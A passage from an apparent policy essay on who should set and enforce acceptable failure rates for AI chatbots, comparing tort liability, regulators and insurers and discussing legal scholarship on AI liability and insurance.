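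Ramakrishnan considers making a company pay extra damages for an injury if it had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. He also considers making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent bodies checking their work.

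Finding independent experts may be hard, though. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading companies founded many of the organisations that test AI models, and that these organisations depend on the companies for access. A regulator would face the same shortage as an injured family, but it could have a legal right to the data, which outside testers usually lack.

The first argument for relying on courts is that they are flexible. Judges dealt with railways and cars without waiting for a legislature to foresee every accident. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers whether AI is enough like other technologies since the Industrial Revolution that it needs no special legal treatment. Courts also compensate people, which fines do not, and they can consider harms that legislators overlooked, such as deaths that happen one at a time. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability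 for Artificial Intelligence*, finds product liability especially promising because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself.

In their 2026 paper *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing tort principles can handle many AI cases with little change. A jury doesn't need to understand why a model gave a particular answer to decide whether the company acted reasonably or whether a safer design existed. They think the harder problem is choosing between one rule for all AI and different rules for different uses. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat every AI system as a product, or every one as a service. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting.

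This approach suits chatbots because the same model can draft a contract and talk to a suicidal teenager, and no single failure rate makes sense for both. The drawback is that a company would have to predict which rule a court would apply to each use, and state courts could disagree for years.

Courts are also poorly suited to setting an acceptable failure rate for every company. A jury's verdict on one death doesn't establish an acceptable rate, and another jury can reach the opposite verdict on the same evidence. A regulator can hear from crisis services, patients and developers and apply one limit to every company. But a regulator may be too close to the industry or choose a lenient limit, so complying with that limit should be evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

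### Insurers as regulators

Insurers could charge developers more for higher failure rates even if no law sets a limit. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares AI with driving, where insurers offer advice and give safe drivers a discount. If premiums for AI depended on safety standards and certification, developers would save money by being careful. Compulsory insurance would also guarantee victims some compensation.

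Suppose one family in ten successfully claims $10 million from the invented company. An insurer would expect to pay $260 million a year. The first $50 million fix would halve that, so an insurer that knew the failure rate could offer the company a discount of up to $130 million a year for making the fix. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to ask for the failure rate, which developers do not publish.

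Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears that AI liability is uninsurable are exaggerated. Many ordinary liability policies already cover it "silently", because their wording is broad enough to include AI without mentioning it. Abraham and Sharkey expect more "affirmative" policies that expressly cover particular AI losses. Cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

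Silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer that has not thought about AI will not charge more for a dangerous chatbot. Affirmative cover could do more, but the comparison with cyber insurance has limits. Insurers can spread the risk of hacking across thousands of businesses, whereas a few companies make most of the popular chatbots, so many claims could arrive at once. The largest developers may also be rich enough to go without insurance.

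Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, not on every injury. If bereaved families rarely sue, or if courts decide that chatbot answers are protected speech, premiums will be low however often the chatbot fails. Insurance can therefore enforce a standard that courts or regulators have set, but it can't replace the decision about how many failures to accept.
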